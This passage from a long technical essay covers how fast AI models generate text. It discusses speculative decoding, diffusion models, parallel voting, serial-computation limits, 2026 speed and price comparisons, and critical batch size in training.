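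Drafting takes time too, because the small model also writes one token at a time. If one of its passes takes a fraction c of the large model's time, the speedup is the average number of tokens per check divided by 1 + gc. In Leviathan and colleagues' experiments c was below 0.05, which would give a speedup of at least 2.95 in the example. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured c of about 0.125 for a Llama model with 70 billion weights and a drafter with 1 billion, and an estimated c of 0.375 for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and a drafter with 0.6 billion. With the same a and g, the speedups fall to 2.3 and 1.3. If the large model is itself relatively small, it already runs fast, so a separate drafter speeds it up less.

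The same problem appears when fast hardware runs the large model. *Exstill* (2026), which argues for a new chip design, cites a time of about 1.9 milliseconds per token for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with one user on a GB200 system. Drafting six tokens with a separate model takes about 7.6 milliseconds. Even at 80% acceptance, the system would produce about four tokens every 9.5 milliseconds, which is slower than running the large model without drafts.

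### Multi-token prediction and measured gains

Newer drafters avoid some of this overhead by using work the large model has already done. EAGLE-3, a widely used method, adds a small layer that drafts from the large model's internal state. In *multi-token prediction*, developers train extra layers along with the main model to predict tokens further ahead. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes one deployment in which these layers supply the draft and the main model still checks it.

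The guesses become less accurate the further ahead they are. When Liu, Yu and colleagues tested multi-token prediction in GLM-4.5-Air on hard science questions, the acceptance rate was 92% for the first drafted token, 68% for the second and 38% for the third. One likely cause is that the public version of the model includes only the layer trained to predict the first drafted token, so the software must reuse it for the others.

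Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) measured several methods in *SPEED-Bench*, using a batch size of 32 and three drafted tokens. The table shows some of their results alongside those from Liu, Yu and colleagues and from *Margins, Not Windows* (2026).

| Model | Drafter | Requests at once | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Abramovich and colleagues) | Separate small model | 32 | 1.60 |
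| Llama 3.3 70B (Abramovich and colleagues) | EAGLE-3 | 32 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Abramovich and colleagues) | Multi-token prediction | 32 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-Next (Abramovich and colleagues) | Multi-token prediction | 32 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning tasks (Liu, Yu and colleagues) | EAGLE-3 | Medium batches | 1.64 to 1.80 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, science questions (Liu, Yu and colleagues) | Multi-token prediction | Medium batches | 1.3 to 1.8 |
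| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics (*Margins, Not Windows*) | EAGLE-3 | 1 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics (*Margins, Not Windows*) | EAGLE-3 | 16 | 1.14 |

All these gains are below twofold, although Leviathan and colleagues reported two- to threefold on an older model. The gains are smaller partly because ordinary generation has become faster. *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026) reports smaller speedups than the original EAGLE-3 paper, and explains that the serving software it used had already removed delays from ordinary generation. Drafting and checking also take extra time. DeepSeek R1 produced 2.55 tokens per check but ran only 1.45 times as fast, so each round took about 1.8 times as long as an ordinary pass.

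Erdil's economic model had predicted a similar gain in throughput, 66%, for Llama 3 70B at a fixed cost per token if the large model accepts 80% of the draft. It predicted a doubling for Llama 3.1 405B.

The gains from drafting shrink in larger batches because other users' requests use up the chip's spare arithmetic capacity. With a five-token draft, the chip must process six positions for every request. An H100 that reaches its arithmetic limit at 296 requests without drafting would reach it at about 49 with drafting. In *Margins, Not Windows*, most of the gain had already disappeared at 16 requests, so other overheads probably matter too. Sparse models may keep more of the gain, since arithmetic rarely limits them, but checking several tokens also means reading more experts' weights.

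The speedup also depends on how predictable the text is. For Llama 3.3 70B with EAGLE-3, Abramovich and colleagues counted 3.0 tokens per check for programming and 2.0 for role-play, so the model could write code about 1.5 times as fast as role-play. The simplest drafter, which copies phrases from earlier in the text, slowed generation down in their tests. But Liu, Yu and colleagues found that it can give up to twice the speedup of the EAGLE methods when a user asks for small changes to a program, because most of the output repeats the input.

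The large model can also check several alternative drafts at once. On one mathematics test, this raised the speedup for a single request from 1.65 to 1.85, but with 64 requests, generation was slower than without drafting. Liu, Yu and colleagues estimate that a system that always switched to the best drafting method could reach a speedup of 4.9. This is an upper limit for the methods they studied, because no real system can know in advance which will do best.

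In theory, none of these methods changes the quality of the output, but Liu, Yu and colleagues sometimes got different text with drafting than without it. They also got different text without drafting when they changed the batch size, and attribute this to small rounding differences in the chip's arithmetic. The changes didn't consistently make answers better or worse, so they aren't evidence that drafting reduces quality.

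### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of noise or blanks and revises all the positions together over several passes, so it doesn't have to write from left to right. If a block of 256 tokens takes 32 passes, the model produces eight tokens per pass on average, without a separate drafter.

Words chosen at the same moment can't depend on each other. If a sentence could end equally well in "Los Angeles" or "New York", a model that chooses both words at once may write "Los York". More passes can correct such mistakes, but they use up the time saved by choosing words together.

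*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which a diffusion model predicted text about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. The paper also describes such models' performance as mediocre as outputs get longer. The studies it cites for this date from 2021 to 2024, so newer models may do better.

Diffusion models can also write the draft in speculative decoding, where the large model's check protects quality. According to *Exstill*, a method called DFlash drafts a whole block in one pass, and its developers report a best result of 2.5 times the speedup of EAGLE-3. Such a drafter removes the wait between drafted tokens, but every token after the first rejected one is still wasted.

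### Parallel attempts

A company can also use the spare arithmetic to run several attempts at the same problem and take the most common answer. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 3 to 32 billion weights. On 500 competition problems, a 32-billion-weight model became nearly 10% more accurate when it made 16 attempts instead of one, with almost no extra delay. At 64 attempts, accuracy was only slightly higher than at 16, and the growing key-value caches had begun to slow each pass.

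Voting among parallel attempts used nine times as many tokens as a single long chain of thought to reach the same accuracy, but it was 1.6 times as fast because each attempt was shorter. With another model, it was 1.4 times as fast. Combining parallel attempts with speculative decoding worked better than either alone, and the first model reached 82.3% accuracy within a minute this way.

Other experiments seem to favour the single chain. In data that Liu, Preechakul and colleagues cite, long chains beat voting on four sets of mathematics problems when both used the same total number of tokens. But one chain of 32,000 tokens takes about 16 times as long as 16 simultaneous chains of 2,000. The long chain should usually be the better choice for someone who pays by the token, but voting may be better when time is short.

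Voting stops helping once the most common answer is clear. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will almost certainly win given enough attempts. If the model is right 20% of the time but makes the same mistake 30% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

A *verifier*, a program or person that can recognise a correct answer, removes this problem because only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, that chance is 96% with 64 attempts. Wang, Motwani and colleagues chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a program to check. In practice, attempts by one model are rarely independent, and Gwern warns that redundancy among them can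 ruin the gain.

Suppose each attempt takes eight minutes and one in 20 succeeds. One copy working alone needs 20 attempts on average, or 2 hours and 40 minutes. If 64 copies work at the same time, at least one will probably find a solution in the first eight minutes. A million copies would also take about eight minutes, unless one of them found a much shorter solution.

### Problems with no known shortcut

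Some long calculations can be shortened by doing parts of them in parallel. With enough circuits, for example, the sums in a matrix multiplication take only a few rounds of addition. Other calculations seem to have no such shortcut. Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells in steps, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules cover every case, but nobody knows a general way to find a cell's colour after a million steps without going through roughly a million steps.

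Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, makes this distinction precise. The depth of a circuit of simple logic gates is the length of the longest chain in which each gate needs the output of the one before. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call a problem *parallel* if circuits can solve it for inputs of size N with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of N and a depth that grows no faster than some power of log N. They call every problem outside this class, known as TC, *inherently serial*. For an input of a million bits, log N is about 20, so a depth of (log N)² would be about 400 rather than a million.

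A single forward pass is even more limited because its depth is fixed. A model with 80 layers uses the same 80 layers for a ten-word question and a hundred-page document. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The proof assumes that the model stores numbers with limited precision, as all real models do.

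A chain of thought adds depth because each token the model writes carries a result from the last layer back to the first. With 50,000 tokens, an 80-layer model can put a calculation through 4 million layers in sequence. Merrill, Sabharwal and others have proved that this lets transformers carry out serial calculations that don't fit into one pass. The tokens are useful because each one can build on those before it, but this also means the model has to produce them one at a time, which is slow.

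Diffusion adds much less depth than you would expect from its number of passes. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove that if a diffusion model's network can only solve problems in TC⁰ in one pass, the whole model is limited to the same class, even with infinitely many passes. The theorem applies when the answer has a fixed size and the network has learned the standard diffusion task well. A model that writes one block after another, using each block to work out the next, might still solve harder problems, but it would again have to wait for its own output.

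### What is proved and what is assumed

The limit on a single pass is a theorem, but nobody has proved that any of the problems ordinary computers can solve efficiently are inherently serial. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input size. Some problems in P, including Rule 110, are *P-complete*, meaning that a fast parallel method for any one of them would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Most experts think that no such method exists.

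Liu, Preechakul and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They also write that transformers without a chain of thought are "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in general, which is true by definition. But the claim that Rule 110 is such a problem depends on the assumption. A weaker assumption would be enough to show that a single pass can't solve Rule 110, but nobody has proved that one either.

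Even if the assumption is true, extra hardware can replace serial steps, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, each with two possible results. A machine could guess every combination of results, about a million, check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. With 100 steps there are about 10^30 combinations, far too many for any machine. Speculative decoding avoids having to try every combination because the next few words are often easy to guess, while the results of a hard calculation usually aren't.

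### How much real work is serial

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis goes beyond the theorems by claiming that progress on many important machine learning tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. It argues that predicting the positions of colliding billiard balls must be as serial as computation in general, because the balls can imitate any computer. It also argues that even school math word problems consist of sums that depend on earlier sums, much as gates in a circuit depend on earlier gates.

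The argument about word problems is weak. A typical school problem has only a few dependent steps, and many of those could fit into one forward pass. Theorems about problems that grow without limit have little bearing on problems that stay small. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues concede that their claims concern the worst case. Most instances in practice may have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The researchers also exclude problems so hard that the obstacle is the total amount of computation rather than the order in which it must be done.

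Experiments suggest that serial steps are useful. In one, a network of 8 narrow layers controlled a simulated humanoid body better than a network of 4 layers that were each 16 times as wide. This is good evidence that depth can help more than width, but it doesn't rule out a parallel method that controls the body equally well.

Models also use serial tokens on problems that don't need them. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.2 on three problems, with 500 examples at each size. The problems included deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list and whether a path connects two points in a network. Without reasoning, accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning, the answers were almost all correct, but the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

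Both tasks have known fast parallel methods. The first is in TC⁰, so in principle a suitable transformer could do it in a single pass. A long chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a problem is inherently serial. The model may just not have learned a parallel method, in which case better training could save much of the time.

*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) applies the hypothesis to the more practical task of improving code and fixing bugs, where each change affects what the programmer has to do next. It also describes such serial work as close to the worst case for current hardware. But most large programs have parts that several people, or several copies of a model, can improve separately. The serial portion is the longest chain of changes that each depend on the one before, and nobody seems to have measured its length in ordinary work.

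Suppose a model writes 50,000 reasoning tokens at 100 tokens per second, which takes 500 seconds. If the longest dependent chain is 10,000 tokens and copies of the model could write the other 40,000 in parallel, the time could fall to 100 seconds. Reducing it further would require shortening the chain or generating tokens faster.

People also have to take dependent steps in order, so an AI that works faster than a person keeps that advantage on an inherently serial problem, but running many copies of it doesn't help.

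## Speeds on offer, their price and the room left

When each step depends on the one before, a task finishes sooner only if a single stream runs faster. Since early 2026, the leading AI companies have sold faster streams at a higher price. At standard prices, their best models write roughly 50 to 90 tokens per second, or six to ten times the 380 words per minute of clipped inner speech. The fastest service for a leading model writes up to 750 tokens per second, about 89 times the rate of inner speech.

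### Current speeds and prices

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes independent speed measurements. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists 75 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* lists 67 for Fable 5.1 and 141 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Two news reports give similar speeds for other large models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for DeepSeek's largest model.

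Measurements of this kind can understate serial speed. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines output speed as output tokens divided by the total time of the request, which includes the wait for the first token. If a model takes 2 seconds to start and then writes 1,000 tokens at 100 per second, its measured speed is 83 tokens per second. Companies' own figures tend to overstate serial speed, because they usually give the highest speed a customer might see.

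Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. Anthropic adds that the gain is mainly in tokens per second and does little to shorten the wait before the first token. The premium has fallen quickly since the service started in February 2026, when the same speedup cost up to six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

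Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs 20% less. If that speedup applies to the speeds Artificial Analysis measured, Fable 5.2 writes up to about 87 tokens per second at the standard price and 216 in fast mode.

IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's fast service, GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, reaches 300 tokens per second in Codex, the company's programming assistant. Developers with direct access to the model pay $300 per million output tokens for up to six times the standard speed. That is also six times the standard price, which is $50 according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*.

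OpenAI uses Cerebras's wafer-sized chips for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, written for Cerebras, Er (2026) claims that the model runs at up to 750 tokens per second for a select group of customers, and that this is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5. That ratio compares Cerebras's best speed with an ordinary measurement of a competitor, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

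Smaller models run even faster. In February 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a reduced version of its programming model, and claimed more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. The same month, the start-up Taalas announced a chip with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, and claimed about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Taalas stored many of the weights in 3 bits each and acknowledged some loss of quality.

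| Model and service | Hardware | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Date | Multiple of 380 words per minute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Not disclosed | 53 | $25 | July 2026 | 6 | News report |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not disclosed | 66 to 67 | $50 | Autumn 2026 | 8 | Independent measurement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not disclosed | 75 | – | Autumn 2026 | 9 | Independent measurement |
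| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not disclosed | 78 | – | August 2026 | 9 | News report |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not disclosed | Up to 87 | $40 | November 2026 | 10 | Calculated from company claims |
| GLM-5.2 | Not disclosed | 141 | – | Autumn 2026 | 17 | Independent measurement |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | Not disclosed | Up to 216 | $80 | November 2026 | 26 | Calculated from company claims |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | Not disclosed | Up to 300 | $300 | September 2026 | 36 | Company claim |
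| Model with 70 billion weights | Groq | About 300 | – | 2026 | 36 | Research survey |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Cerebras | Up to 750 | – | August 2026 | 89 | Company claim |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | Over 1,000 | – | February 2026 | 118 | Company claim |
| Llama with 70 billion weights | Cerebras | 1,500 | – | 2025 | 178 | Company benchmark |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas | About 17,000 | – | February 2026 | 2,000 | Company claim |

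The fastest models are mostly not the most capable. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 lead on speed, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 lead on intelligence. GLM-5.2 is about twice as fast as Fable 5.1 but scores 34 on the company's intelligence index, while Fable 5.1 scores 53. In the 2024 market data that Erdil used, the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150.

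A large model isn't always slow, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but runs about as fast as other leading models, because it uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Hardware can also matter more than size. GPT-5.6 Sol is up to ten times as fast on Cerebras chips as in its standard service, which makes it faster than many much smaller models on ordinary chips.

Fast thinking looks cheap next to human labour at these prices per token. An hour of text at 380 words per minute is about 30,400 tokens, which would cost $1.52 at GPT-6 Astra's standard output price and $9.12 at its Ultrafast price. These amounts exclude the charge for input, which can be large when a model repeatedly rereads a long context. The comparison also assumes that a model's words accomplish as much as a person's.

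### One fast copy or many slow ones

An operator can divide the same chips among many slow streams or a few fast ones. In Erdil's simple model of chips in a ring, chips in a cluster of the fastest size spend roughly a third of their time reading weights and two thirds waiting for each other. Each token therefore takes only about three times as much chip time as it would if the chips never waited.

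Llama 3 70B runs about ten times as fast on a cluster of 26 H100s, the fastest size, as on a single H100, but costs only 2.6 times as much per token. Spending more doesn't raise the speed any further.

Erdil calls the threefold figure unrealistic because it assumes unlimited bandwidth between chips, which would let even the fastest cluster serve about 300 requests at once without slowing any of them down. On a real network, a faster service has to handle fewer requests at once, so fewer customers share the cost of the chips.

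In his fuller model, which includes network limits, extra speed becomes much more expensive. The next table compares two settings for several models. The efficient setting balances speed against price in a way that roughly matches the 2024 market. The fastest setting serves one request at a time, and its cost is based on Erdil's rental price of $2 per hour per H100. Both settings use a small model to draft tokens.

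| Model | Efficient speed (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens | Fastest speed (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 107 | $0.27 | 189 | $71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 61 | $1.31 | 122 | $219 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 116 | $1.10 | 215 | $36 |
| GPT-4, rumoured design | 61 | $4.53 | 106 | $2,400 |

Cost rises steeply as speed nears its limit. For Llama 3 70B, the last 77% increase in speed multiplies the cost by about 260. Nobody would choose that exact setting, since a slightly larger batch would be nearly as fast and far cheaper.

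Actual prices fall between the two models. Anthropic charges twice as much for up to 2.5 times the speed, and OpenAI charges six times as much for up to six times the speed. Both offer much more speed for the money than the steep end of Erdil's curve, but less than the k² rule, which would give four times the speed for twice the price and 36 times the speed for six times the price. But prices are only a rough guide to costs, because companies can add a markup or sell at a loss to attract customers.

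Running six separate jobs side by side on standard GPT-6 Astra would take as long as running them one after another on a single Ultrafast stream, and would cost a sixth as much. The Ultrafast stream is worth the extra money when each job needs the result of the one before it, or when the first result is urgent.

Erdil also estimated how much customers value speed. He assumed that a token's value grows as a power of the speed at which it arrives, and found that a power of about 3 fitted the services on sale in 2024. By that estimate, a token delivered 2.5 times as fast is worth nearly 16 times as much. Almost everyone should then buy Anthropic's fast mode, which offers that speed at twice the price. But Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and for work where cost matters more. The estimate may be right for people waiting for an answer, but it's too high for much of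 today's automated work.

### Serving programs instead of people

Many requests now come from agents, programs that call a model, act on its reply and immediately call it again. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-less LLM Serving*, measured how much more a machine can produce when nobody is reading the output as it is generated. Services for people typically aim to deliver the first token within half a second to two seconds, and each later token within 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that waits for the whole reply doesn't benefit from either target.

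A long prompt can delay everyone else's tokens. To meet the targets, the software splits the prompt into chunks and generates tokens for other streams between them. Smaller chunks make the waits shorter and more even, but they reduce throughput because the chips must read the weights again for every chunk.

The researchers ran a model with 32 billion weights on eight Nvidia H20 chips. They replayed 1,000 agent sessions of ten rounds each, with the pauses between rounds removed. With contexts of about 8,000 tokens, the smallest chunks reduced total output by 15%, from 6,400 to 5,440 tokens per second. The loss was 40% at 32,000 tokens and 60% at 64,000.

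Those are the strictest settings. With chunks of 8,192 tokens, which the researchers treat as typical of real services, removing the limit raised output at the longest context by 20%, from 4,260 to 5,130 tokens per second. When requests arrived at a human pace, the gain was only 1.9%, because the chips had spare capacity.

The average agent also finished sooner without the limit. With 128 sessions running at once, 5,130 tokens per second is about 40 per session, compared with 33 under the typical setting. The response targets make a stream's pauses shorter and more predictable, which matters to a reader but hardly at all to a program. They don't make the stream faster overall.

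Guaranteeing high serial speed is much more expensive. Lian and colleagues cite earlier work in which a target of about 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second, reduced throughput by 85% to 93%. Each token would cost roughly 7 to 14 times as much. That result depends on the hardware, since 20 milliseconds was close to the limit set by memory bandwidth.

The experiment makes the gains for agents look as large as possible, because real agents often pause while a tool runs. The prototype also had communication failures at 256 simultaneous sessions. But the 20% gain gives operators a good reason to move agents to cheaper, less responsive services. An agent working on one urgent problem would still need a fast stream.

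### Earlier forecasts

In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 370 words per minute, almost exactly the inner-speech rate. That year, Steinhardt's median prediction was that large language models in 2030 would be 5 times as fast as people, with even odds of a speed between 0.5 and 20 times. He thought that the practical benefits of more speed would diminish beyond about that point. By 2026, leading models ran at 6 to 10 times human speed, above his median but still within his range.

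Steinhardt's second prediction has been less accurate so far. He expected that a customer could raise the speed from 5 to 125 times human speed, a 25-fold gain, by paying five times as much for computation. That would require about 1,060 tokens per second. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast gives up to a sixfold gain for six times the price. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast comes closer, at 89 times human speed, but it depends on special chips, whereas his estimate relied on spreading a model over many ordinary ones.

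Better chips alone would probably not change the standard speeds dramatically by 2030. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips raises the speed available at a fixed cost by about 25%. Four generations would raise speeds by a factor of about 2.4, from today's 6 to 10 times human speed to about 15 to 25 times. Larger models could cancel some of that gain, and better software could add to it.

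In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of a model at about 50 times human thinking speed by September 2027. If humans think at 380 words per minute, each copy would write 422 tokens per second. Cerebras already claims a higher speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, so this speed is plausible. Running that many copies is harder. Together they would write 127 million tokens per second, which would cost about $550 million a day at GPT-6 Astra's standard price and $3.3 billion a day at the Ultrafast price. A company running its own model would pay less than these list prices.

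In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulated minds (computer simulations of individual human brains) that typically run about a thousand times as fast as people. A language model would need to generate about 8,400 tokens per second to match that. Taalas claims twice that speed, but for a model with only 8 billion weights. Hanson's forecast remains untested, because nobody has emulated a human brain and an emulation might have quite different bottlenecks from a language model.

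### Further cuts in latency

Gwern argues that existing services are far from any physical limit and lists ten ways to speed them up. The argument starts from a 2025 Cerebras demonstration in which a Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote a program in about 1.5 seconds. Some of the methods already work, while others are little more than ideas.

| Method | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Storing weights in fewer bits | In common use, with gains of about 1.5 to 2.6 times at 4 to 4.5 bits |
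| Racing several short chains of thought | Up to 1.6 times as fast as one long chain in experiments |
| Chips designed for language models | On sale, up to ten times as fast for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Weights built into the chip | Announced for a model with 8 billion weights |
| Replacing written reasoning with a few passes | Early research on small problems |
| Preparing replies to a user's likely answers | Technically straightforward, gain unknown |
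| Programming languages designed for models | Conjecture |
| Much higher clock speeds | Conjecture at the speeds proposed |
| Retraining a model as one mass of logic gates | Conjecture for large models |
| Calculating with light | Not ready for leading models |

The proposed programming language would have a huge standard library and very little punctuation or repetition, so a model could write a whole program in a few tokens. This might save a lot of time, but models learn from existing code, and there would be none in the new language at first. The programs would also be hard for people to check.

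Preparing replies in advance is more practical. While a user considers a question, the system can work out what to do for each likely answer. If the user gives one of those answers, they see almost no delay. The work done for the other answers is wasted, so the method suits questions with two or three likely answers better than open ones.

Building the weights into a chip avoids most of the delay from reading memory. At Taalas's claimed speed, each token from Llama 3.1 8B takes 59 microseconds. The model has 32 layers, so with four matrix multiplications per layer in series, each multiplication takes less than half a microsecond. A larger model would need many such chips, which would have to exchange results. The owner also has to make new chips to change the weights, a serious drawback when companies replace their best models every few months.

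Gwern suggests going further and retraining the network until its layers merge into a single dense circuit of logic gates. In principle, this could shorten the longest chain of operations. But the proposal depends on shrinking a large model repeatedly without losing the abilities that made it useful, and Gwern offers no experiment showing that this is possible. Optical chips are further along, though Patel and Singh judge that they are not yet ready to run the largest models in production.

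Five independent gains of 2.7 times each would reach Gwern's guess of about 10 milliseconds, but several of the methods remove the same delay. For example, storing weights in fewer bits helps when a chip spends most of its time reading them from memory, but it helps much less once the weights are part of the circuit.

Gwern tries to make 10 milliseconds seem more achievable by comparing it with a virtual-reality headset, which draws a new frame in about that time on cheap hardware. This is weak evidence for language models, because a headset can calculate millions of pixels in parallel, whereas the tokens of a program usually depend on earlier tokens.

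### Heat and demand

Heat is a serious obstacle to the highest clock speeds. Gwern imagines circuits immersed in coolant and running at 100 gigahertz, more than 50 times the clock speed of an H100. A chip's power rises at least in proportion to its clock speed, so an H100 running 50 times as fast would draw at least 35 kilowatts. The chip, with an area of about 8 square centimetres, would then give off about two thirds as much heat as the same area of the Sun's surface. Faster clocks usually need higher voltages, so the actual power would be higher still. A circuit in which only a few parts switch at any moment would run cooler, but cooling it at 100 gigahertz would still be a very hard engineering problem.

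A single fast stream also uses far more energy per token than batched requests do. A set of chips with the memory bandwidth and power of one H100 could write 24 tokens per second for one user of a 70-billion-weight model, which at 700 watts is 29 joules per token. With a full batch of 296 requests, the same power produces about 7,100 tokens per second, or 0.1 joules per token. A single stream at 10,000 tokens per second would draw about 290 kilowatts if it used 29 joules per token.

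Keeping the weights next to the arithmetic circuits can greatly reduce a chip's energy use, because it avoids most of the energy needed to fetch them. Heat therefore limits fast streams much more on today's ordinary chips than it would on specialised ones.

Limited supply may keep fast service expensive for a while. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, and that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory will last at least until the end of 2027. A fast stream also takes up chips that could have served many slower streams. Even so, Anthropic's premium for speed fell from six times to twice the standard price during the shortage.

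Demand is harder to judge. IT之家 lists incident response, live customer service, market news and interactive programming as uses for Ultrafast. Gwern doubts that anyone would ever need a complicated program in a few milliseconds rather than tens of milliseconds. For most office work, a ten-millisecond answer is worth very little more than a one-second answer.

Competition is the main exception. Gwern points out that a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades, and that a robot hand with a high-speed camera can always win at rock-paper-scissors by reacting to its opponent's move. In both cases a simple system beats a more intelligent but slower one. Such contests depend more on fast reactions than on long reasoning, so a small model on a chip like Taalas's may be enough for them long before a leading model can run at the same speed.

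## Learning: data, training steps and feedback

Fast reactions and fast reasoning both use skills that a system already has. Learning a new skill takes much longer, because training makes a long series of small changes to a model's weights, and each change builds on the one before.

A model can also follow instructions or examples in its context as soon as it has read them, but this doesn't change its weights. It starts the next conversation without that knowledge unless someone supplies the text again, so lasting skills normally require training.

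### Training as a series of updates

In training, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, such as the next token at every position in a set of documents. A *backward pass* then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The software adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the next batch runs on the new weights. Each round is one *update*, so

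training time = number of updates × time per update

A batch here is a group of training examples rather than users' requests. Chips can process the examples in parallel, so with enough chips, a larger batch need not take longer. A larger batch also gives a more accurate gradient, because the quirks of individual examples average out, which allows a larger change to the weights in each update. Training therefore needs fewer updates, but once the gradient is nearly exact, doubling the batch again hardly helps.

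McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a relation between the number of updates, S, and the number of examples, E, that a model needs to reach a chosen level of performance:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

Smin is the fewest updates training would need with unlimited examples, and Emin is the fewest examples it would need with unlimited updates. The *critical batch size* is Emin/Smin. At that size, training takes twice Smin updates and twice Emin examples.

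Suppose a training run needs at least 10,000 updates (Smin) and at least 10 billion tokens (Emin), so the critical batch size is 1 million tokens. To finish in 11,000 updates, S/Smin − 1 must be 0.1, so E/Emin − 1 must be 10 and the run needs 110 billion tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Updates | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
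| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |
| 100 million | 10,100 | 1,010 billion |

Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 100 million tokens takes about a hundred times as many chips but makes training only twice as fast.

The relation fitted most of the training runs that McCandlish and his co-authors tried, from recognising images to playing video games. The critical batch size varied from 20 images for a small image model to at least 10 million observations for the team game Dota 2. It tended to grow at least tenfold during a run, because as the model improves, its remaining errors are subtler and it takes more examples to tell how to adjust the model.

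The 2018 paper also proposed estimating the critical batch size from the amount of noise in the gradient. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that this estimate was several orders of magnitude too low for two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They measured the critical batch size directly by training saved copies of each model for 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes and looking for the largest batch that did not leave the model noticeably worse. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens.

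Developers can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model this way with 43% fewer updates and a slightly lower final error. If each update took the same time as before, training would be 1.75 times as fast.

Larger training runs still need more updates. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, not on model size. In their fit, it grows as the amount of data to the power 0.47. With 100 times as much data, the batch can be about 9 times as large, so the run takes more than 11 times as many updates.

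### Limits on the size and length of a run

Each update also takes a minimum time, because data has to pass through every layer forwards and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used this minimum to calculate the largest model anyone could train in three months, regardless of the number of chips.

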